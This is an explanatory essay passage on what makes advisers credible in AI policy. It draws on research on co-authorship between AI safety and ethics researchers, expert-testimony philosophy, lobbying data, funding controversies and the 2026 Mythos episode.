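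| Jade Leung | Long-term AI governance | Technology chief, British institute | Research group, then OpenAI |
| Michael Kratsios | Investment, then national AI strategy | President's science adviser | Returned with the same president |

Most of these people had worked on something other than powerful AI, which fits the idea that credibility can carry over. But they had more often worked on security, business or AI research than on near-term AI policy. Several had also worked at a think tank or research group that already focused on advanced AI. At CSET and GovAI, Buchanan, Matheny and Leung had colleagues who later worked in government or at AI companies, so it's hard to tell how much their expertise mattered and how much their contacts did.

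### Do researchers cross between the two fields?

The best data on movement between the fields are about researchers, not officials. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and used keywords and a language model to pick out those mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. They classified authors by which keywords their papers matched. The co-author network covers 4,564 people with at least two papers, of whom 1,233 had written only on safety, 1,003 only on ethics, and 2,328 on a mix of the two.

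Their best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They also found that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. Those rates imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the fields, so the share within a field is (277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100), or 83.1%. The numbers fit only if the calculation leaves out the mixed authors, who are just over half of the network.

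If the two groups of specialists had chosen partners at random, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a field. So people who work on only one subject do mostly collaborate within their own field. But the 83.1% figure excludes people who work on both subjects, who are the relevant group for someone hoping to move from near-term policy to powerful AI.

The count of such people may also be too high, because the safety keywords include "explainability" and "AI transparency". A researcher who helps banks explain their loan decisions could count as mixed without ever having thought about advanced AI.

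Roytburg and Miller write in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people hold most co-author networks together, so this result is little evidence about the divide between safety and ethics in particular.

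The divide also looks smaller when measured by distance. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. But pairs of ethics authors were slightly less likely to be connected this closely, at 15.0%.

Governments can also bring together people who would not have chosen to write a paper together. Raji, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contributed to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired in 2025. But Roytburg and Miller criticize the report for largely neglecting bias and fairness. If they are right, some near-term specialists contributed without having much effect on what the report covered.

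### The people nobody asked

Evidence from appointments has a serious weakness because it leaves out people who prepared for years and were never asked to advise. Suppose a panel has five members from near-term AI policy and five from cybersecurity. If 1,000 people had prepared through near-term policy and 100 through cybersecurity, the chance of a seat was 0.5% by the first route and 5% by the second. Someone choosing a career needs those percentages, but a list of members shows only that five people came from each field.

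This problem can also make the near-term route look worse than it is. Hardly anyone worked in AI policy before about 2015, so very few people now in their fifties or sixties could have made a career of it. Clayton, Michael and Kupor were already well established in other work by then. That no near-term specialists are at the top of Trump's task force is therefore only weak evidence that the route fails, and many more of them could hold such posts by 2040.

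The UN is one of the few bodies that could provide better data. It had more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 seats. If it published their backgrounds without their names, researchers could see whether people from near-term policy were chosen more or less often than applicants with similar experience in other fields. The data would still leave out people who didn't think it was worth applying.

Able people also tend to do well whatever route they take. Matheny might have become just as influential if he had worked on nuclear weapons instead of pandemics. To find out what near-term work adds, researchers would need to compare people who were similar at the start. A fellowship that places people in government could track the applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, and count how many in each group were advising on frontier AI ten years later. The program would have to be large,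 because few people in either group would reach such a position.

Membership lists also leave out staff. Clayton won't personally write all of the task force's recommendations, and a 30-year-old staffer who spent five years on procurement rules may draft the most important paragraph. If near-term expertise mostly carries over at that level, the membership lists wouldn't show it.

An invitation to advise also doesn't show that the advice was good. Governments choose advisers for loyalty, fame, nationality and availability as well as judgment. Bernard Baruch had advised presidents for decades before he took charge of the American plan for international control of nuclear weapons and argued for it poorly. A fairer test would be to record what advisers recommend and predict, then check it later. Matheny's old agency did this for geopolitical forecasts, in the tournaments where researchers first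 identified superforecasters. No government is known to keep such a record for its AI advisers.

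## How do decision-makers judge which advisers to believe?

Governments don't seem to track how often their AI advisers' predictions turn out to be right, so officials have to judge advisers in other ways. Suppose a minister has until Friday to decide whether to ask a company to delay a new model. A researcher who tested the model thinks it could help an amateur break into a power company's network. A policy specialist with ten years' experience in government thinks the tests were unrealistic. The minister can't repeat the tests and doesn't fully understand the report on them.

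In the *Charmides*, Plato asks how someone who isn't a doctor could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and has no reliable opinion of their own. The layperson could judge the experts by their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and by how many other experts agree with each. All five can help, but most are harder to use for transformative AI than for medicine.

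### What can a layperson go by?

Goldman calls a claim esoteric if only experts can check it. Much of the researcher's argument would be esoteric, including whether the tests had revealed everything the model can do. The minister can still watch the two advisers argue. If the researcher answers every objection and the specialist keeps failing to, Goldman counts this as some evidence that the researcher knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters can produce them too. A minister who relies on them may unfairly favour people from near-term policy, whose years of appearing before committees will make them sound well informed about frontier models whether or not they are.

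Counting how many experts agree is easy but can be worthless. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. This could be the case if the second expert ran a separate experiment, or checked the first one's reasoning and found no errors.

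Many people who advise on transformative AI have worked at the same few research groups and read the same papers, so ten briefs that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Agreement between AI ethics and AI safety researchers should count for more, because the two groups seldom rely on each other's work. Narayanan and Kapoor have joined the *AI 2027* forecasters in supporting transparency and auditing, and that agreement should also count for more, because neither side was likely to be repeating the other's view.

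Goldman treats a degree or licence as another form of agreement, since it means that established experts were satisfied with someone's training. But no professional body certifies people to govern transformative AI, so the minister can only look at credentials in related fields, such as a doctorate in machine learning or a long career in procurement, and guess how relevant they are.

An adviser's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may be due to companies choosing to study drugs they expected to work, but it would still be sensible to trust the nonprofit-funded studies more.

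Evidence about advisers' interests is most useful when only one adviser has something to gain, which is unusual in AI. People who build frontier models often own shares in the company, outside testers depend on companies for access, and groups that campaign about AI risk would find it harder to raise money if the risk turned out to be small. A specialist in hiring law may have less at stake in a frontier model's release than any of them, which is an advantage over better-informed rivals.

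Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can often check predictions they couldn't have made. Only an expert can say today whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if laypeople can't follow the calculations.

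Advisers on AI can build this kind of record on the next model's abilities, but not on decisions without precedent. The minister could look at an adviser's near-term record instead, but that helps only if people who are right about near-term questions are more likely to be right about transformative AI.

Levy objects that using this sort of evidence well takes expertise, which laypeople lack. The minister's difficulty in interpreting credentials is a fair example. But the minister has to decide by Friday and will use some of this evidence anyway, so it still helps to know when it misleads.

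### When is a near-term record informative?

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that an adviser's judgment about transformative AI deserves trust. The adviser has got 8 of 10 near-term predictions right, such as whether a bill would pass or how a new model would score on a test. How much this record should change the official's estimate depends on how often advisers who are unreliable on transformative AI also get such predictions right.

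Say that sound advisers get them right 80% of the time and unsound ones 60%. Under Bayes' rule, the official multiplies the starting odds by the chance that a sound adviser would produce this record, divided by the chance that an unsound one would:

(0.8^8 × 0.2^2) ÷ (0.6^8 × 0.4^2) ≈ 2.5

Odds of 1 to 1 become 2.5 to 1, so the official's belief that the adviser is sound rises from 50% to about 71%.

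Now suppose unsound advisers get the calls right 78% of the time. The same calculation gives a ratio of only 1.01, and the official's belief stays near 50%, because an unsound adviser would be almost as likely as a sound one to have the same record.

| Adviser's record | Belief if unsound advisers are right 60% of the time | Belief if they are right 78% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 71% | 50% |
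| 10 of 10 | 95% | 56% |
| 80 of 100 | Over 99% | 53% |

A long record of the wrong kind of calls doesn't help much. With the 78% rate, an adviser would need to make about 770 calls and get 80% of them right to raise the official's belief to 71%.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI advisers, and they probably differ a lot between types of prediction. Someone can correctly predict that a standards committee will miss its deadline and still be badly wrong about AI. Predicting how well the next model will hack requires some idea of how fast AI is improving, so predictions of that kind should be more useful for telling sound advisers from unsound ones.

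Even so, the 2022 forecasting tournament looks more like the 78% case than the 60% case, because superforecasters and AI experts had similar short-term records even though they disagreed about extinction.

The calculation also assumes that the predictions are independent and that the official sees all of them. If ten correct predictions all came from expecting fast AI progress, they might deserve only as much weight as two or three independent ones. An adviser who made 30 predictions and mentions only the best ten deserves even less credit.

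### Trust built on small issues

A record of accurate advice may be good evidence of competence but poor evidence of honesty. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a decision-maker who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Both know the truth, and the decision-maker finds out after each decision whether the adviser told it. An enemy who lies will lose the decision-maker's trust, so an enemy can benefit from giving accurate advice for a long time and lying only when a decision is important enough.

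Juan Pujol García, a British double agent known as Garbo, gained the trust of German intelligence in the Second World War and used it to mislead the Germans about the Normandy landings. For years he mixed inventions with true information, much of it harmless or too late to use. Three days after the landings in June 1944, he reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans believed him and kept strong forces there for weeks.

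An example shows when an enemy would wait to lie. Suppose the enemy would gain 1 unit by lying about a small issue, 10 by lying about a medium one, and 100 by lying about a huge one. The enemy thinks there is a 5% chance that a huge issue will come up while the official is still listening. Ignoring other future issues, the enemy's credibility is worth 5 units (0.05 × 100). The enemy will therefore tell the truth about small issues, where a lie would gain 1 unit and lose 5, but will lie about a medium one.

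On small issues, a friend and an enemy would behave identically here. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so even a hundred honest reports on them would not change the official's beliefs about the adviser's motives. One honest report on a medium issue would be much better evidence, because an enemy would have been tempted to lie.

An adviser's record on near-term policy is weak evidence of how honest they will be about transformative AI, because the stakes are so much higher. For example, an official can't infer much from ten years of accurate advice on chatbot disclosure about how honest the adviser will be on whether to halt a training run. The official has better evidence if the adviser was once honest against their own interests, for instance by recommending against a rule that their own organization had campaigned for.

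Muehlhauser's public advice to build credibility first and use it later may make this problem worse. Most people who follow it presumably share the official's goals and expect to deserve the trust they gain, but an enemy would follow the same plan. An official who reads the advice may therefore wonder what an expert on hiring software plans to use that credibility for. People who have said from the start that they worry about transformative AI give officials less reason to suspect a hidden aim.

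Even well-meaning advisers can behave like Sobel's enemy. Credibility is worth protecting only if there are more decisions to come. Someone who sincerely believes that the next two years will settle humanity's future has little reason to protect their credibility beyond then, and may be tempted to exaggerate a danger to an official who cares more about jobs.

### Does the name on the report matter?

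Officials rarely do these calculations, but they do use an author's affiliation as a shortcut. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Doberstein (2017) asked policy analysts in the British Columbia government to rate the credibility of research summaries on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a way for couples to reduce their tax. For half of the analysts, Doberstein randomly changed the names of the authors or organizations but left the text alone.

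The new names changed the ratings substantially. A summary from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage research when correctly attributed. According to Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, attributing the same summary to University of Toronto academics raised the odds of a higher credibility rating by nearly 300%. When Doberstein attributed work by Toronto economists to a left-leaning think tank, its odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

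These effects are large for a change of name, but changes in odds can sound larger than they are. If an analyst had a 50% chance of giving a summary one of the higher ratings, a 300% increase in the odds would raise that chance to 80%, and a 68% decrease would lower it to about 24%.

In *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016), Doberstein found the same pattern among 701 analysts in four Canadian provinces. They gave academics a "credibility bonus" and think tanks and advocacy groups a "credibility penalty". Doberstein thought it was reasonable to be wary of organizations whose conclusions always match their ideology. But in UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), he also worried that analysts were "giving academics a free pass".

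These results suggest that an AI adviser's employer may affect their credibility as much as their knowledge does. A researcher who leaves a university for an advocacy group could immediately lose some credibility with officials, even though their expertise is unchanged. A think tank inside a university, such as CSET at Georgetown, may avoid part of this loss.

The experiments don't show whether a career in near-term AI policy makes an adviser more credible, though, because Doberstein varied the author's organization and not their past work. The analysts also rated research on wages and taxes, subjects they may know well enough to have political views about. A better test for AI would show officials the same memo on frontier models and tell half of them that its author used to audit hiring software.

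Irrelevant facts about the messenger can also influence decision-makers. Hawkins's *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge* describes a trial that offered more than 2,000 Peruvian officials access to a website summarizing research. The officials showed much more interest when the invitation came from American students than from Peruvian ones, even though a student's nationality reveals almost nothing about the quality of other people's studies. The messenger's gender made no difference, and neither did telling officials that other people were interested.

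### Which messages do officials respond to?

Affiliation matters less once officials start to consider what a proposal would do. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between made-up options with randomly varied features to show which features influence their choices. Policymakers cared most about the size of a programme's effect, whether it suited their circumstances and whether it was feasible. The quality of the evidence, including the method behind it, influenced them much less.

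People with near-term policy experience should do well under these conditions, because they know which agency could carry out a proposal and what it would cost. But if officials pay little attention to the evidence that a proposal works, they could easily adopt a feasible plan based on a bad guess. This is a bigger danger with transformative AI than with most programmes, since nobody can yet measure the effect of a treaty on superintelligence.

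The best experiment on AI policy itself tested what gets legislators' attention, and is reported in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators, randomly assigning each legislator one of six versions of the email. The emails told a story, gave expert information with a fact sheet, or only described the think tank. Each of these three kinds had one version about economic and technological competition and another about ethics and social effects.

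In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Schiff and Schiff tested whether expert information and stories engaged legislators more than a plain description did. They counted how many legislators clicked on a link or signed up for an online seminar. Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another was about competition between the United States and China. The competition and ethics versions did equally well.

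Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed laws on AI or if their legislature had more staff and resources. The ethics version worked equally well with both parties, though Schiff later asked in *How new issues become polarized* whether AI policy would stay as bipartisan as it first appeared.

These results are mildly encouraging for near-term specialists, who have plenty of true stories about people whom AI has harmed. People who mainly worry about superintelligence had few such stories in 2021, although the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 have given them some. But a click shows only that a legislator was curious, and all the emails came from the same think tank, so the experiment can't show whether legislators would have paid more attention to a different sender.

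An adviser trusted by one well-informed legislator may influence many others who have never heard of the adviser. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on randomly chosen bills. Legislators took cues from their best-informed colleagues, and when those colleagues changed their minds, others followed. But when 20 legislators follow one colleague, their agreement is no stronger evidence that the adviser is right than that colleague's judgment alone.

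### Do contacts matter more than knowledge?

Washington's lobbyists provide the best data on this question because they sell both connections and expertise. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) studied about 37,000 people who lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2008. The study counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if their work was concentrated on particular issues.

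The study then examined what lobbyists did when politicians changed committees. Suppose a congresswoman moves from a health committee to a defence committee. A lobbyist who mainly sells knowledge of health policy would stay with health and get to know her replacement, while one who mainly sells access to the congresswoman would start working on defence.

Many lobbyists followed politicians who changed committees onto new issues. On average, a lobbyist and a politician who had moved had only 0.16 new issues in common. An earlier donation raised that number by 17% to 77%, with the strictest comparisons giving the lower figures. Lobbyists followed politicians from their own party but not the other.

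This is the closest thing to direct evidence that contacts carry over from one subject to another. A legislator who learned to trust someone on hiring software may well agree to meet them again after joining a committee that oversees frontier AI. But the contact can lose much of its value when the politician leaves office. Bertrand and colleagues cite research showing that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 20% of their revenue when that senator left office.

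Clients also paid more for contacts than for knowledge. Lobbying firms have to report what they earn from each client, and the average report was for $63,200. Having a lobbyist with a relevant connection added 8 to 10% (roughly $5,000 to $6,300), while having a relevant specialist added 3 to 5% (about $1,900 to $3,200). In Bertrand and colleagues' estimates of what individual experienced lobbyists added, specialists earned no premium, while people who had worked in the White House earned 12 to 15% more.

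When spending on an issue rose, more lobbyists started to work on it, but most of the newcomers were not specialists, and the specialists' average earnings stayed about the same. If AI policy works this way, someone who spends ten years on it should expect many well-connected generalists to join the field when it becomes urgent. The corporate lawyers and investors who lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force fit this pattern, though they are officials, not lobbyists.

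Expertise did seem to help lobbyists reach politicians from the opposite party. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, and the share was about 9 percentage points higher among specialists. Bertrand and colleagues think politicians consulted these specialists for information, since two advisers with opposite biases can keep each other from exaggerating. By the same reasoning, an official who asks an AI company about a model's risks should also ask one of the company's critics.

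Fees are an imperfect measure of whom politicians believe. A client might pay for a meeting that changes nothing, and useful knowledge can be cheap because it is plentiful. Bertrand and colleagues note that lobbying firms can bring in experts from universities or industry when they need them. That may be harder for frontier AI, because few people know how to test the newest models and many of those who do already work for the companies that build them. Donations are also a rough proxy for trust, and most policy advisers cannot rely on them.

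### Relevant and fair as well as believable

An official can believe an adviser and still ignore the advice. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) studied how scientific information reached people who managed water, farming and fisheries. It concluded that the information has to seem salient, credible and legitimate to its potential users. Salient information bears on a decision they face, credible information meets their standards of scientific quality, and legitimate information comes from a process they consider fair. Their later article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), reached the same conclusion about efforts to use science for sustainable development.

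Cash and colleagues give the example of farmers who need to know when the season's rain will start. Even a perfect forecast of how much rain will fall is not very salient to them. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a huge scientific review, failed in a similar way because the governments it was meant for had little interest in its questions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists were involved.

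Near-term experience probably helps most with salience. Someone who has worked in a ministry knows that a warning about frontier models is more useful before the budget than after it, and that the minister needs to hear which decision it affects. This experience may add little to credibility if officials doubt its relevance, and legitimacy depends heavily on who else takes part. For example, PCAST's report on AI risks is salient because the task force asked for it, but critics can reasonably doubt its legitimacy because heads of AI companies sit on the council.

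Improving one of these qualities can damage another. Cash and colleagues note that scientists who work closely with decision-makers are more likely to answer the right questions, but their answers may also look politically influenced. An adviser who spends years inside government could therefore become more useful to the minister but less believable to the opposition.

Cash and colleagues also found that information usually has little effect if it falls below some minimum of credibility, salience or legitimacy, even when it does very well on the other two. For example, a plan for international inspections will usually have little effect if the countries facing inspection had no part in writing it, even if it comes from a former standards negotiator with an excellent reputation.

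## How do advisers lose credibility, and how do they regain it?

Even a negotiator with an excellent reputation can lose it within months. Officials stop listening to advisers whose warnings seem not to come true, who take sides in a political fight, who depend on money from someone with a stake in the answer, or who miss what turns out to matter. All of these have happened in AI policy, both to people who work on present harms and to those who worry about extinction.

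### When a warning seems not to come true

After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, groups worried about frontier AI told officials that such models might soon help people make biological weapons. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that the groups liked this example because it made the danger easy to picture. They usually hedged in their own documents, but people who heard about the scenario in short meetings and press coverage remembered it without the hedges. When tests then suggested that existing models were of limited help, the groups that had relied on the example lost credibility, which Leicht calls a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect.

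Two of the best-known tests came out in January 2024. RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave similar tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had studied some biology. Those with access to GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

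These tests were good evidence about the models of 2023 but much weaker evidence about later ones. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at Britain's AI Security Institute getting a chatbot to produce a recipe for making anthrax at home. A recipe is still far from a working weapon, but an official who dismissed the warning in 2024 probably assumed that because models couldn't yet help make one, later models wouldn't be able to either.

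The near-term camp has had false alarms too. Many people warned that AI-generated fakes would swamp the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

The best measurements of the effects of false alarms come from weather warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people in places where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that a false alarm over Hurricane Bertha in 1996 had little influence on whether people on the Carolina coast evacuated for Hurricane Fran two months later. People seem to forgive a false alarm more readily when they can see why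 it was reasonable.

How an adviser phrases the warning also matters. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to salt a town's roads each night, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the false alarms had little effect on whether people followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions.

When an adviser gives a probability of an attack, officials can calculate how much a year without one should count against that adviser. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack within a year at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and an official thinks either is equally likely to be right. If no attack happens, the official's belief in the first adviser should fall only from 50% to about 48% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.99)). An official who remembers only "AI will help terrorists" will count the same year as a failed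 prediction. Tornado warnings also expire, usually within an hour, but warnings about AI often have no end date, so critics can declare them false at any time and supporters never have to agree.

### Taking sides

California's SB 1047 forced many advisers to take sides publicly. Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it. Leicht thinks some allies hurt the bill's supporters, such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which opponents could easily portray as just wanting less AI. Many critics kept opposing the bill even after its author had made substantial concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective the next time, because they now knew each other and which arguments worked.

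In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. But California passed the lighter SB 53 that same year, so the defeat of SB 1047 did not discredit AI regulation for long.

The fight over SB 1047 did not seem to hurt the most prominent advisers either. Governor Newsom asked Li to help lead California's report on frontier AI less than two months after she publicly criticized the bill, and Bengio remained chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. But both were already famous. A junior analyst who had campaigned for the bill might have had more trouble finding a job with a legislator who had opposed it.

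In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether advocacy lowers a scientist's credibility. They showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a social media post in which a fictional climate scientist described a finding, called for action in general or recommended a particular policy. People rated him about equally credible in five of the versions, including the one in which he argued for limits on power plants' carbon emissions. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations.

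Endorsing a candidate is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in October 2020. The following summer, in an experiment published in 2023, Floyd Zhang told some of about 4,000 Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less, and their requests for its articles on COVID-19 vaccines fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Trust rose only slightly among Biden supporters, and the endorsement had little effect on participants' views of the candidates.

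So arguing for a particular rule seems much safer for an adviser's credibility than backing a politician, at least with the public. Neither experiment included officials, who might be less forgiving of an adviser who has campaigned against their bill.

An adviser who endorses no one can also lose an audience if their whole subject becomes associated with one party. This happened to specialists in algorithmic bias. In July 2025, as PPC Land recounts, Trump barred the federal government from using AI models with ideological biases or social agendas. His AI Action Plan that month also told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. Someone who had spent years helping NIST measure unfair errors was still as competent but much less welcome in Washington. Nobody planning a career in 2018 could have been sure that this would happen to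 bias rather than, say, export controls.

### Who pays the adviser?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), three senators leading Congress's work on AI each had a fellow. Another senator, who was working on AI licensing, had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared the fellows would draw attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner.

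The critics had some reason to ask about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reports Deborah Raji's objection that a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could comply with it.

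Most of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and places them in government. According to TYT (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy said it was separate from Horizon and denied having a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. But the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, and that a related foundation gave $11.8 million in 2023.

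Even if all these replies are true, the critics still have a point, because a funder doesn't have to give anyone instructions if the programme mostly attracts people who already share the funder's concerns. But congressional offices badly needed people who understood AI, and a fellow who believes in extinction risk may also be the only person in the office who can explain how a model works. To find out whether the money changed policy, researchers would have to compare the actions of these offices with those of similar offices that had no fellow.

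That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND replied that it exists to share its expertise with policymakers. David Sacks, President Trump's first AI czar, later spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". He and other opponents could use the funding to dismiss a whole group of advisers without discussing their advice.

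Funding also creates credibility problems for people who work on present harms. In 2019 the Technical University of Munich opened an Institute for Ethics in AI with $7.5 million from Facebook. Facebook said it would not direct the research, much as Open Philanthropy later said of the fellows. But a professor at the institute who concluded that Facebook's algorithms were mostly harmless would still have had trouble persuading people.

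Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues measured this kind of suspicion in 2012. They gave 269 American doctors summaries of made-up drug trials that differed in rigour and funding source. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government's National Institutes of Health had. The doctors marked down rigorous company trials as much as sloppy ones. If officials react the same way to AI advisers, careful work won't make up for funding that officials distrust.

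Giving up a financial interest may help an adviser regain credibility. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined the British institute. The company's value was about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, when the Times interviewed him in May 2026, could soon have reached $900 billion. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave up his stake in an AI safety company after opponents of SB 1047 accused him of wanting the bill to create business for it. Sobel's model suggests why this works, since an adviser who only wanted to profit from an official's trust would be reluctant to give up so much to gain it. But few advisers have a stake to sell, and advisers still need someone to pay their salaries.

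### Missing what mattered

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, seemed well prepared to advise on powerful AI. It brought together leading universities, and in 2019 its researchers wrote the government's guide to using AI ethically and safely in public services. But when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted experts on frontier models in 2023, he set up a new taskforce under Ian Hogarth, which became the AI Security Institute.

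Critics said that the Turing Institute had overlooked large language models. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) quotes a 2023 report by the Tony Blair Institute, which found little or no mention of these models in the Turing Institute's most recent strategy. Martin Goodson, then at the Royal Statistical Society, called the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". A critic in UnHerd (2025) complained that the institute often seemed to get lost in highly politicized debates about ethics.

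The Tony Blair Institute made much the same criticism of Cambridge University and the government's own AI strategy. It thought that none of the official channels for advice had picked up on language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. The Turing Institute was not alone in missing them, though noticing such developments was more clearly its job.

An interest in ethics doesn't explain the Turing Institute's failure either. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors wrote about the risks of large language models two years before ChatGPT. Worrying about superintelligence also didn't guarantee foresight. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* devotes far more space to copying human brains into computers than to anything resembling a language model. But the book came out in 2014, when language models were still poor, while the Turing Institute had more than two years to notice GPT-3.

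The institute responded that it was moving from a large number of projects to a more focused approach, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. It didn't dispute the complaint about language models in this response, which came too late to keep the government's confidence. In 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told the institute to put defence and national security at the core of its work, as UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025) reports. Projects on online safety and health inequality faced cuts, staff complained to the charity regulator, and the chief executive resigned that September.

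A 2026 review by the Alan Turing Institute's public funder found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money not yet satisfactory, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026). Officials' concern had apparently shifted from the quality of the institute's research to its choice of topics.

Advisers can't protect themselves from this by warning about everything. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues surveyed people in tornado-prone parts of the United States and found that those who thought the National Weather Service had missed more tornadoes or raised more false alarms trusted it less. An adviser who warns more often will miss less but raise more false alarms, so reducing both requires better forecasting.

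### What changed Washington's mind?

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Trump had already revoked Biden's order requiring developers of powerful models to test them and share the results with the government. That June, the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. Yet on June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that set up government review of frontier models before release.

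The immediate cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Within three days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation*. Vance attended a White House briefing, then held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies. He was alarmed that such models could attack small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews in *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*.

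Officials had some reason to suspect a sales pitch, since Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful, and the government was fighting it in court. But a foreign government and a rival company soon produced much the same evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute published its own tests of Mythos six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

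Bessent's reputation probably helped too. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, seldom dealt with AI policy, but she was receptive to his concerns about the financial sector. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quotes a source saying that the private sector and operators of critical infrastructure trusted Bessent as "a sober actor". He had made his career as an investor, and his credibility on finance carried over to AI because the danger had become part of a Treasury secretary's responsibilities.

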